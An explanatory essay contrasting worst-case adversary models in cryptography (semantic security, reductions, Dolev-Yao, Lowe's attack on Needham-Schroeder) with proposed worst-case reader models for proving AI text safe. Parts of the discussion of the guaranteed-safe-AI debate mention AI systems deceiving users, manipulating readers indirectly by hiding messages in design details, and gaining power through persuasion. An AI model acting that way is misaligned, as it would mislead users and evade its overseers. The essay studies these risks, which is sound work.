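# Why worst-case adversary models work in cryptography and worst-case reader models fail for AI text

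## What is an adversary model, and what would a reader model be?

An adversary model is a precise statement of what a system's attackers can do. Cryptographers have used adversary models since the 1980s. They write one down before they prove anything about a cipher, and the proof then covers every attacker who fits the description, including those with methods nobody has thought of yet. A reader model, which is still mostly an idea, would similarly state how people may act after reading text written by an AI system, so that someone could try to prove the text safe for all of them.

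Suppose a clinic encrypts a patient's record and sends it over the internet. The clinic loses almost nothing if an attacker covered by the encryption's security proof gets the file, because the file is useless without the key. Now suppose the clinic also prints a leaflet on household cleaning that warns people never to mix bleach with ammonia because the fumes are poisonous. This is good advice, but nobody can certify that it is safe for every reader. One reader may learn from it how to poison a neighbour, and another may misread it and mix the two. Only people with the key can use the encrypted record, whereas anyone who understands the warning well enough to follow it also understands it well enough to misuse it.

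An *adversary class* is the set of attackers that a security proof covers. It limits their resources (how much computing power they have) or their permitted moves (whether they can alter messages or only listen), but not their strategy. A *reader class* would likewise be a set of readers narrowed by some stated limit. The *unrestricted reader* is a model with no such limit, so it allows any response to any text.

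Guarantees can also be absolute or relative. An *absolute guarantee* caps the total probability of harm. A *relative guarantee* caps only the probability the system adds to a stated baseline, such as the same town without the leaflet, or with the warning already on the bottle. Let *b* be one way the readers might behave. For every *b* the model allows, the absolute guarantee requires P(harm | text, *b*) ≤ ε, and the relative guarantee requires P(harm | text, *b*) − P(harm | baseline, *b*) ≤ ε. In a town where poisonings happen anyway, no leaflet could meet a strict absolute guarantee, but a leaflet that changed nothing would meet the relative one.

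An *empty bound* is an upper limit that is true but rules nothing out, such as "the probability of harm is at most 100 per cent". A worst-case analysis that allows any possible reader gives only an empty bound, because it always includes a reader who responds to the text by doing harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its model of people

The family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI states most fully the ambition to prove things about an AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It starts from the weakness of testing. Testers can miss failures, and users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

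Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what a given AI output would cause. A *safety specification* defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the AI, or a single output, against the specification and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. Without a world model, the verifier could check only relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that a reply contains no word from a banned list. With one, it can check the reply's consequences. Most consequences of text depend on how a reader responds to it, so the world model has to include the reader.

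People are hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues remark that a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and open to inspection would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose *nondeterminism* instead, in the sense used in automata theory. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, though a behaviour may itself involve chance. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours. With two people and three possible behaviours each, it has nine combinations to check, and the guarantee fails if the specification fails for any of them.

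The unrestricted reader comes from this proposal, though Dalrymple and colleagues do not recommend it. They leave the choice of the set open. A modeller who chooses a small set must then argue that no real person falls outside it. Without such an argument, the modeller must keep adding behaviours until the set contains every possible one. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the strictest kind of specification, one that holds in all possible worlds, might suit a system's sensors but is out of reach for social phenomena.

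One of the paper's examples, a medical agent that diagnoses disease and recommends treatment, shows how easy it is to leave the reader out of a world model. The agent's world model consists of the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to illness. It doesn't include what the patient does with the recommendation. Elsewhere, the paper acknowledges that a robust definition of a chatbot that never gives "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out badly depends on many facts about the person and the situation. One could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract beliefs from a system whose workings are opaque. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

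A model may not need to make exact predictions if it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen, and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts a system's temperature below 50 degrees. The model can be right without giving the exact temperature, and that is enough if the specification only forbids 60 degrees. Ammann's more ambitious example is showing that a virus cannot infect a human. Without simulating a body, it would suffice to pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

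So an overapproximation may raise false alarms, but it must still approve some cases to be useful. A commenter in a discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that a conservative model that cannot tell safe code from code with an unknown security hole will never let any code run. Similarly, a reader model in which any sentence might set off any action is sound, but it would block every text, including the leaflet.

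Leaving out the awkward readers also makes a proof less reliable, because the proof depends on the accuracy of its model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

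A reply in the forum thread on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees do not require an entirely accurate world model, citing cryptography and aircraft controllers as examples. It adds that a monitor can watch for signs that the model has gone wrong and switch the AI to a safe mode. The comparison with cryptography is only partly reassuring. A proof about a cipher need not predict what attackers will do, but it does need the stated limit on them to be true, and nobody has yet stated such a limit for readers. Monitoring also helps less with text than with aircraft, because the AI has usually finished its reply by the time a reader does something the model left out.

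### Two routes from text to harm

Text can lead to harm through *misuse*, where the reader uses it against somebody else, as the poisoner does with the leaflet. It can also cause *harm to the reader*, who is misled, frightened or manipulated. A reader model has to handle these differently, because the reader is the attacker in misuse but the victim in the second case.

Misuse fits the cryptographic pattern fairly well. The reader is an attacker with aims, skills and other sources of information, and one can ask what the text adds to them. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argued along these lines in a comment under Ammann's post. He wrote that security needs a model of the adversary, and that if the adversary can attack only through the digital channels the designers provided, proofs about the software are enough. For a machine that synthesises DNA, he would have a biosafety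 board draw up a list of permitted sequences. The proof would then need to show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, not which sequences are dangerous to people.

When the harm is to the reader, the roles are reversed, with the text as the attack and the reader as the person the proof is supposed to protect. Limits on computing power or network access don't help here, because they don't measure how credulous, ill or lonely someone is. The limit would have to be on what words can do to a mind, while still allowing the effects people want, such as changing their opinions. Harm to the reader can also lead to harm to others, since a deceived reader may injure people in good faith.

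### The dispute over chatbots

Even Ammann, who co-authored the 2024 paper and supports the framework, does not consider it a promising way to build a safe chatbot, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She thinks the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, where the law of large numbers does not average out their differences. The operator of an electricity grid can plan for the combined demand of a million households without knowing when any one of them will boil a kettle, so Ammann recommends the approach for grids and supply chains. Averages do not help with a worst-case claim about readers, because a single reader can make it false.

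One critic in the comments under the post, who had been at the workshop where the paper was drafted, complained that advocates exclude natural language when they discuss feasibility but appeal to the dangers of current AI when they argue that the work is important. The same critic called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a sound overapproximation that was not also vacuous. Another cited Ammann's remark that the framework is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology, and asked how one would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The most concrete answer in the comments was a proposal to set psychology aside and limit how many bits of information reach a person.

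A similar discussion had already taken place in the thread on the original paper, where a sceptic asked for a specification that would let an AI "radically change my ideas" without driving the person insane. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, answered instead that AI at roughly human level or above should have no influence on people's minds except by achieving goals that people had agreed on beforehand. This answer also appears in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*. For example, a robot that puts up a solar panel may please the owner by doing so, but should not be free to chat. In another comment, he imagined such robots "only talking to people via a highly structured script". General-purpose chatbots of that capability would have to wait until researchers had solved what he called ambitious value alignment, meaning AI that reliably wants what people want.

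Joe Collman replied that this still leaves a malicious system free to manipulate people indirectly, which he would expect something with "guaranteed" in its name to prevent. Dalrymple had mentioned one way to do this, hiding messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design, and hoped that a complexity penalty would reduce the risk. Collman doubted it would, partly because a system can manipulate people just by leaving things out. He also objected more generally that if a system may produce output that is helpful in ways its designers had not considered, it can presumably also produce harmful output they had not foreseen.

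This is a good argument against certifying open-ended conversation, but it is not an impossibility proof. To approve a reply that no one foresaw, a verifier has to rely on some general property of the reply. If that property separated good influence from bad, the verifier could approve unforeseen help and still block unforeseen harm. Collman's point is strong because nobody in the exchange could name such a property for influence on a mind. Dalrymple's script doesn't need one because it excludes all unforeseen help, and therefore most of what people use a chatbot for.

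Dalrymple has since changed his mind about much of this, though not because he found the missing property. In Alfour and davidad's *Dialogue* (2026), he argues that the most capable language models have picked up a general concept of goodness, and that this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Vals reports in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* that Dalrymple now thinks scaled-up language models are unlikely to end up killing everyone. This bases confidence on the AI's character instead of a proof about readers, and it does not imply that readers are any harder to manipulate. Dalrymple agrees that models still often try to deceive their users, and he puts the chance that an AI with extreme powers of persuasion could gain a decisive strategic advantage at between 20 and 60 per cent.

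Dalrymple also says that his renewed confidence came from talking to the models, and that this ought to make some people suspicious. Vendrov writes in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either Dalrymple is right and technical alignment is basically solved, or the models have talked one of the field's best-informed people into a mistake. Dalrymple's ideas changed radically after long exposure to AI text, and the people arguing about it have no agreed test for whether he learned something or was misled.

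Ammann's view of where proofs belong has meanwhile become policy. She now directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as technical advisor. One part of the programme was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than the general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progressed faster than expected, which falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from open release, and the agency dropped its planned second round of those projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds that timely international agreement on putting a verified gatekeeper between AI and the world has become less likely. The programme's applications are now in cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall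 as his leading candidate for a first demonstration. It would protect connections that power grids and air traffic control now run over the open internet. Cryptographers know how to describe the adversary in that setting, an attacker on a network.

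## How can an encryption proof cover every attacker?

An encryption proof does not need to specify the attacker's method because it shows that any successful method would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no one can solve.

An attacker can succeed without recovering the message. Somebody who can't read the clinic's record, but can tell from its encrypted form whether a test came back positive, already has the part that matters. A definition of success therefore has to count partial leaks. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes the same problem in card games. Two people playing poker over the telephone have to hide each card completely, because a leak of its suit or colour would spoil the game, and an earlier scheme for telephone poker did leak a bit of information about the cards.

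Their answer was *semantic security*, which requires that an eavesdropper who has a message's *ciphertext* (its encrypted form) can efficiently work out nothing about the message that they couldn't have efficiently worked out without it. Suppose nine in ten of the clinic's tests come back negative. An attacker who has intercepted nothing can guess "negative" and be right 90 per cent of the time, and no cipher can prevent that. If the cipher is semantically secure, an attacker who has the encrypted result can beat 90 per cent only by a margin too small to matter. The same must hold for every other fact about the message, including one that the attacker picks after studying the encryption method. The guarantee is relative to what the same attacker could do without the ciphertext.

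### The game with two messages

Nobody could check every fact about every message one at a time, so cryptographers usually work with a simpler test. It takes the form of a game between the attacker and a *challenger*, who stands in for the honest user. In the version that Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, call the bit-guessing game, play goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and gives them to the challenger.
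2. The challenger picks a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and hands back the ciphertext.
3. The attacker answers 0 or 1, depending on which message the ciphertext seems to contain.

Against the clinic, the attacker might submit "positive" and "negative", which conveniently have eight letters each. A coin toss wins half the time, so the interesting quantity is how much better than guessing the attacker does. Cryptographers call it the *advantage*:

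Advantage = | P(answer 1 | challenger encrypted *m*₁) − P(answer 1 | challenger encrypted *m*₀) |

If an attacker answers "1" in 70 per cent of the games where that is correct and in 40 per cent of the games where it is wrong, the advantage is the difference, 0.3. This attacker wins 65 per cent of games overall, which is 15 percentage points more than a coin toss, and the advantage is always twice that excess. The advantage is 1 for an attacker who never errs and 0 for one who learns nothing.

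The modern definition of semantic security requires that every efficient attacker have a negligible advantage in this game. It is equivalent to the definition about facts and eavesdroppers, which surprises many people, according to Boston University lecture notes. Hiding which of two messages the sender chose is therefore enough to hide everything about any message except its length.

The game lets the attacker choose the messages, which no real clinic would allow for its records. Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a textbook chapter, defends this as the worst case. A cipher that is secure when the attacker chooses the messages is also secure when the attacker only partly knows or influences them, as outsiders often do. Lecture slides by Bellare go further and let the attacker submit one pair of messages after another under the same key. The attacker must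 then say whether the challenger has been encrypting the left-hand or the right-hand messages.

Any cipher that always encrypts the same message the same way fails under that version. The attacker submits two pairs of messages, first "positive" on the left and "positive" on the right, then "positive" on the left and "negative" on the right. If the two ciphertexts are identical, the attacker knows that the left-hand messages were encrypted. Goldwasser and Micali therefore built coin tosses into encryption, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

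### Which attackers count as efficient?

There are two ways to make "efficient" and "negligible" precise. The asymptotic way describes what happens as keys get longer. An attacker runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *n*, such as *n*³. An advantage is *negligible* if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power. For a 128-bit key, *n*³ is about two million, while the number of possible keys is about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

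These definitions make proofs easy to combine. An efficient program that runs another efficient program a reasonable number of times is still efficient, and a negligible advantage multiplied by a reasonable number of attempts is still negligible. But Boneh and Shoup warn that the definitions capture the intuition "only very crudely". A theorem about keys that grow without limit is of little use to a clinic whose key is fixed at 128 bits.

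*Concrete security* states the same claim with numbers for the attacker's running time, the messages the attacker can have encrypted (the queries), and the largest advantage possible within those limits. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) works out such bounds for common ways of encrypting long messages, including the most popular one at the time, and presents attacks that match them. According to University of Edinburgh lecture slides, these numbers are what people ultimately care about, but they depend on the exact model of a computer and make the theory less tidy.

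Cryptographers set very strict limits on an attacker's advantage. Boneh and Shoup would call a cipher secure for all practical purposes if 10,000 computers running for ten years gave an attacker an advantage of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The University of Ottawa's cryptography lecture notes, *CSI 4108 / SEC 5101* (2026), put the threshold at around 2⁻¹²⁷. Cryptographers set such low limits partly because they can meet them. They also distrust small leaks, because an attacker who succeeds once in a million attempts can often do far better with a little more effort.

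*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) argues that the set of all algorithms that finish within a given time is a poor model of what an attacker can carry out. The set includes every program that would run fast enough if somebody had it, even one with a built-in table that nobody could ever compute. A proof that has to cover such programs may understate the security of a cipher that no real person could break. This is the same kind of false alarm that a sound overapproximation produces. But the set is only somewhat too large, and many ciphers still count as secure against it.

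### Turning an attacker into a solver

A *reduction* is a proof that any attacker who breaks the system could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. It treats the attacker as a black box, a program one can run without knowing how it works.

Suppose a program could recover a random four-digit PIN from its ciphertext 30 per cent of the time, when a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Boneh and Shoup show how to turn any such program into a player of the two-message game. The player submits two random PINs, passes the challenger's ciphertext to the program, and checks whether the program returns the first PIN. The program does so 30 per cent of the time if the challenger encrypted the first PIN, but only once in 10,000 tries if the challenger encrypted the second, because the ciphertext is then unrelated to the first. The player's advantage is therefore 0.3 −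 0.0001, or 0.2999. If no efficient player can have an advantage that large, no efficient program can recover PINs that often, however it works.

This only turns one kind of break into another. The proof must ultimately rest on a problem from outside cryptography. Goldwasser and Micali used *quadratic residuosity*, the number theory problem of deciding which numbers are squares when only the remainder on division by some large *n* counts.

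A toy version with *n* = 21 shows how their cipher works. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 21, which is always 1, 4 or 16. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by 5, which gives a remainder of 5, 17 or 20. The numbers 21 and 5 are public. The receiver also knows that 21 is 3 × 7 and can decrypt by dividing the ciphertext by 3, which leaves a remainder of 1 if the sender encrypted a 0 and 2 if the sender encrypted a 1. Anyone can factor 21, so in real use *n* is the product of two enormous primes known only to the receiver. The proof assumes that nobody without those primes can efficiently tell the squares from the other ciphertexts.

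Suppose the attacker has an advantage of 0.3 at telling "positive" from "negative". In the standard computer encoding, the two words differ in nine bits. We can turn the first word into the second by flipping these bits one at a time, and measure at each stage how often the attacker answers 1. The frequency shifts by 0.3 over the nine steps, so at least one step must shift it by at least a ninth of that, or about 0.033. The strings before and after that step differ in a single bit, so their ciphertexts differ in kind at a single place, where one has a square and the other a non-square. To test whether an unknown number is a square, we put it in that place and run the attacker. The answers are right slightly more often than a coin toss, and Goldwasser and Micali prove that even a slight edge of this kind would refute the assumption.

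Cryptographers had to assume that the problem underlying an encryption scheme was hard because complexity theorists had no way of proving it. According to UMass lecture notes, a typical security theorem limits the probability that attackers with a stated amount of time can break the scheme in a stated security model, assuming that a stated problem is hard. If that assumption is false, the theorem no longer guarantees security.

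### The cost of trying every key

An attacker can always attack a cipher with a short key by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Suppose the attacker can try 2⁶⁰ of them a second, roughly what a billion computers could do if each tried a billion keys a second. A full search would take 2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸ seconds, or about nine trillion years, which is nearly 700 times the age of the universe. An attacker who gave up after one year would have tried about one key in nine trillion.

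The doctor who holds the key can decrypt the record almost instantly. Boneh and Shoup expect an efficient cipher to take 10 to 100 processor cycles per byte, so a 100-kilobyte record takes at most ten million cycles, or about three milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's search but adds very little to the doctor's work.

A cipher can be insecure even when trying every key would take years, because there may be a shortcut. The substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Trying them all would take about eleven years, even at 2⁶⁰ trials a second. But an attacker who knows that an email begins with FROM can immediately find every F, R, O and M in the message, and letter frequencies reveal much of the rest. The reduction guards against shortcuts by showing that any efficient one would also solve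 the hard problem.

### One bit and unlimited computing power

Some encryption, such as the *one-time pad*, is secure even against attackers with unlimited time. Suppose the clinic wants to send the doctor a single bit, 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one. They have agreed in advance on a secret key bit, chosen by tossing a fair coin. The clinic sends the message unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1.

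| Message | Key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (negative) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (positive) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (positive) | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who intercepts a 1 knows that either the test was positive and the key was 0, or the test was negative and the key was 1. The coin made both keys equally likely. The attacker can easily try both keys, but one gives "positive" and the other "negative". More computing power doesn't help, because the ciphertext alone doesn't contain the answer.

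The advantage is exactly zero, however the attacker chooses an answer. Let *a*₀ be the probability that the attacker answers 1 after seeing the ciphertext 0, and *a*₁ the probability of answering 1 after seeing the ciphertext 1. These two numbers describe any strategy. Whichever message the clinic sends, each ciphertext appears half the time, so the attacker answers 1 with probability (*a*₀ + *a*₁)/2 in both cases. The difference is therefore zero for every *a*₀ and *a*₁.

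The drawback is that each bit of the message needs its own fresh key bit. To send a one-gigabyte video, both sides must first share a one-gigabyte key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no perfectly secret cipher can use a shorter key. For example, if a two-bit message has only a one-bit key, an attacker can decrypt the ciphertext with both possible keys and get at most two of the four possible messages. The attacker then knows that the message isn't any of the others.

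Keys can be short because attackers have limited computing power. An attacker with unlimited power could decrypt a long message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every key and discarding those that produced nonsense. Cryptographers exclude that attacker from the class their proofs cover so that people can use keys short enough to carry around.

### Why the encrypted record is still useful

With the one-time pad or any modern cipher, the doctor can read the record because the doctor has the key. If the doctor played the guessing game with the key, the doctor's advantage would be 1. So a proof that covers "every attacker" leaves out the intended recipient. If it had to include the recipient, no useful cipher could be proven secure.

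The line between recipient and attacker is unusually clear because it depends on who holds the key, a particular string of bits. The recipient may be as clever or as malicious as the attacker. The University of Ottawa notes trace all of cryptography to such asymmetries in information, and the household leaflet has no such asymmetry between its readers.

Encryption also stays useful because the proof bounds the difference between two situations, not the total harm. Boneh and Shoup illustrate this with a simplified game of internet roulette. A player bets one dollar on high or low, or on odd or even, and wins with probability 18/37, about 48.65 per cent. Now suppose the casino has to publish the winning number in encrypted form before the player bets, and the player may analyse the ciphertext with any efficient algorithm.

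Boneh and Shoup bound the player's gain by comparing this casino with an imaginary one that publishes an encrypted 0 whatever the winning number is. The ciphertext there is useless to the player, who wins exactly 18/37 of the time. If the player did noticeably better at the real casino, one could win the two-message game by running the player and checking whether the bet won. The player's improvement is therefore no larger than the advantage the cipher allows in that game, perhaps 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Players can still lose money, because the proof shows only that the ciphertext makes no real difference to their odds.

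The same argument applies to what an attacker does after intercepting a message. If the clinic worries that somebody will blackmail a patient, it can compare the chance of blackmail when it sends the encrypted record with the chance when it sends an encrypted row of zeros of the same length. If blackmail were noticeably more likely with the real record, a player could do well in the guessing game by checking whether the attacker wrote a blackmail letter, and the cipher would be broken. Some attackers blackmail people at random, but they do so equally often in both cases, so their effect cancels when one probability is subtracted from the other. Boneh and Shoup have to assume that an efficient algorithm can model the player's strategy, and the clinic would have to assume the same of the blackmailer. The argument needs no other assumption about how the attacker responds to the ciphertext.

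This attacker is almost an unrestricted reader, yet the bound is still meaningful because the attacker can't read the text. If two ciphertexts look alike to the attacker, its behaviour can't differ noticeably between them, so we don't need to know what that behaviour would be. With the leaflet, the two situations would be a readable warning and no warning, which a reader can easily tell apart.

Some cryptographic guarantees don't involve subtraction. Shoup (2004) describes security in general as keeping the probability of some event very close to a target, which may be zero or the probability of an event in another game. For forging a digital signature, the target is zero, because an attacker without the signing key should almost never manage it. Absolute guarantees like this are possible where the bad event is the production of a string that only a key holder can efficiently produce, which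 does not describe a poisoning.

Finally, attacking a cipher takes far more effort than using it honestly, which the Ottawa notes treat as a postulate of the field. Julius Caesar's cipher, which shifts each letter by three places, doesn't meet this requirement because breaking it takes no more work than using it. When keys are short, the gap in effort can't be infinite, since trying every key always works eventually, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the key. A poisoner who misuses the leaflet faces no such obstacle, since he can read the warning in the same half a minute as everyone else.

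### What the proof leaves out

A security proof applies only to attackers who stay within its assumptions, and real attackers may not. The Joy of Cryptography chapter lists many assumptions behind the proof for the one-time pad. For example, the two sides must already share a random key and have kept it secret. The attacker must not be able to trick them into using it twice, or to measure how much time or power the computer used to encrypt. The one-time pad also doesn't hide that the two sides are in contact, which may itself be sensitive if, for example, one of them is a cancer clinic.

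The proof also doesn't cover what message length reveals. The game requires both messages to have the same length because most ciphers aren't designed to hide it. A clinic that encrypts "yes" and "no" without padding them to the same length gives away the answer. Boneh and Shoup cite research on an online tax-filing system in which the lengths of encrypted messages revealed a good deal about users' private data.

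The game also assumes that the attacker only listens. With the one-bit pad, an attacker who flips the ciphertext on its way to the doctor reverses the result without learning what it was. A patient who tested positive then goes untreated, even though the secrecy proof is still correct. Cryptographers use other definitions for attackers who tamper with messages, up to the Dolev–Yao attacker, who controls the whole network.

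None of these definitions ensures that the message is good for its recipient. A cipher must be correct as well as secure. Correctness means that decrypting with the right key returns exactly what the sender encrypted, for every possible message. If the clinic writes down ten times the right dose, the cipher must deliver that wrong dose intact and in secret. A cipher that garbled dangerous advice would not be correct. The game ends when the attacker makes a guess, so it doesn't cover what the doctor does after reading the record.

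Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, have tried to apply this style of definition to AI systems. They use one game to test whether a system behaves as it should when nobody interferes, and another to test whether it withstands an attacker with listed powers, such as altering the training data or the prompt. The challenger in the encryption game can decide who won by comparing two bits, but in these games somebody has to judge whether the AI's answer was helpful and harmless. If a user asks when the next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. Villa and colleagues hold that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. They therefore assume that the game comes with a yes-or-no test for both helpfulness and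 harmlessness, and accept that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what the test should be. The test is applied to the answer, so it has to account for anything a reader might later do with that answer before the game begins.

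## What may the Dolev–Yao attacker do, and can a protocol proof include people?

The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network. It can read, block, alter, copy and invent messages, but it can decrypt or forge a protected message only with the right key. Protocol designers need such a model because an attacker can often learn a secret by interfering with messages, without breaking any cipher. Researchers have since added people to the model, including people who do whatever the attacker tells them.

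*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) begins with a *protocol* (a fixed sequence of messages) that looks harmless. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a user's public key, but only that user can decrypt it, with their private key. Suppose the clinic sends the doctor a record encrypted with the doctor's public key. The doctor confirms receipt by sending the record back, encrypted with the sender's public key. An attacker intercepts the first message, replaces the sender's name with their own, and passes it on. The doctor follows the protocol and returns the record encrypted with the attacker's public key, so the attacker can read it.

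Putting the sender's name inside the encryption prevents this attack, because the attacker can't change the name there. But in one of Dolev and Yao's examples, adding a second layer of encryption makes the protocol less safe. The attacker records the doctor's doubly encrypted reply and then starts two new conversations with the clinic, and the clinic's reply in each one removes a layer. Dolev and Yao wanted a formal model because informal arguments about protocols easily miss attacks like this.

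### The attacker's rules

The model replaces strings of bits with symbols. The record encrypted with a key *k* is just the expression {record}*k*, which contains no digits for an attacker to analyse. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, sets out five rules for what an attacker can produce:

- any message it has already seen;
- two messages joined together, if it can produce both;
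- either half of a joined message;
- a message encrypted with a key, if it can produce the message and the key;
- the contents of an encrypted message, if it has the matching decryption key.

Suppose the attacker has {record}*k*₁ and {*k*₁}*k*₂, where the same key encrypts and decrypts. If it also has *k*₂, it can use the last rule twice, first to get *k*₁ and then to get the record. Without *k*₂, no sequence of steps leads to the record. The model puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, but it restricts the attacker's moves, which don't include guessing a key.

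The proof therefore assumes perfect cryptography. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends this assumption by arguing that no protocol could be secure if its encryption were not, and that the attacks of interest are those that bypass encryption. Dolev and Yao also assume that nobody can tamper with the public directory of keys, but they assume very little about the attacker's behaviour. The attacker may even be a legitimate user of the network, with its own keys, who can start conversations with anyone and whom others may contact in good faith.

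### Lowe's attack

That last power turned out to matter for a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Its purpose is to let two parties confirm each other's identity. Each of them picks a *nonce*, a random number for use in a single run of the protocol. If the doctor and the clinic already have each other's public keys, three messages remain. Write *N*ᴅ for the doctor's nonce and *N*ᴄ for the clinic's:

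1. Doctor to clinic: {*N*ᴅ, doctor}, encrypted with the clinic's public key.
2. Clinic to doctor: {*N*ᴅ, *N*ᴄ}, encrypted with the doctor's public key.
3. Doctor to clinic: {*N*ᴄ}, encrypted with the clinic's public key.

Only the clinic can open the first message, so the doctor takes the return of *N*ᴅ as proof of talking to the clinic. Only the doctor can open the second message, so the clinic takes the return of *N*ᴄ as proof of talking to the doctor. This reasoning is plausible enough that somebody published a proof that the protocol was secure, but the proof was wrong. Lowe's attack appeared 17 years after the protocol.

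In the attack, the doctor starts an ordinary session with a medical supplier who has a legitimate place on the network but is dishonest:

1. The doctor sends the supplier {*N*ᴅ, doctor}, encrypted with the supplier's public key.
2. The supplier decrypts this, encrypts it again with the clinic's public key, and sends it to the clinic in the doctor's name.
3. The clinic replies with {*N*ᴅ, *N*ᴄ}, encrypted with the doctor's public key. The supplier intercepts the reply but can't read it.
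4. The supplier forwards it unchanged to the doctor, as if it were the supplier's own reply.
5. The doctor finds *N*ᴅ inside, as expected, and returns *N*ᴄ encrypted with the supplier's public key.
6. The supplier decrypts *N*ᴄ and sends it to the clinic, encrypted with the clinic's public key.

The clinic now believes it is talking to the doctor, who never contacted it. The supplier used only the five rules and broke no cipher, because the doctor did the one decryption that the supplier couldn't do.

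In Lowe's repair, the clinic adds its own name to the second message, which becomes {*N*ᴅ, *N*ᴄ, clinic}. When the supplier forwards this message, the doctor expects the supplier's name, finds the clinic's instead, and stops.

Lowe found the attack with the program FDR. He gave it descriptions of the two honest parties and of the most general intruder the rules allow. He also specified that the responder should complete a session with the initiator only if the initiator had started one with the responder. FDR found a sequence of eight events that violated this requirement. It found no attack on the repaired protocol, but it had checked only a small system with one initiator, one responder and a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

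### What computers can now prove

The attacker follows so few rules that a computer can search through what it might do. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that a proof of secrecy must show that the attacker never derives the secret, in whatever order the participants act and whatever messages the attacker invents. No algorithm can settle this for every protocol in which participants generate new random values, so automated provers rely on heuristics or check only a bounded number of cases.

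*Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) lists ProVerif and Tamarin among the most widely adopted tools. ProVerif focuses on automatic proof, while Tamarin also lets a user guide the search. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) says Tamarin searches for either a proof or a counterexample with no limit on the number of sessions, messages or participants. This removes the need for a separate argument about larger systems, like Lowe's.

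Another approach is to build a sound overapproximation of everything the protocol can do and have a computer check it for attacks. *Formalization of security* (2026) credits Goubault-Larrecq with a method of this kind that produces machine-checkable proofs. So in this field, at least, an analysis can include every behaviour that matters and still approve some useful protocols.

Researchers have applied these tools to software that billions of people use. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) analyzes the protocol that keeps changing the encryption keys during a conversation on Signal, WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. It is the first formal analysis to cover all of the protocol's features, including messages that arrive out of order. In a model that allows for every possible theft of keys, it proves *post-compromise security*, meaning that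 a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has stolen its keys. It also identifies weaknesses and proposes fixes, but has only partial results for some more complex variants. Most of the work was done before October 2025, when Signal added another mechanism to protect against quantum computers. Linker, Sasse and Basin have used Tamarin to verify PQ3, the protocol behind Apple's iMessage, against an attacker who has a quantum computer.

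### From symbols back to real ciphers

Real attackers work with bits and may do things that the five rules don't mention. For years, one group of researchers proved theorems about symbols while another proved theorems about efficient algorithms and small probabilities. *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) began to connect the two approaches with a *computational soundness* theorem, which states conditions under which a symbolic proof also holds for real encryption.

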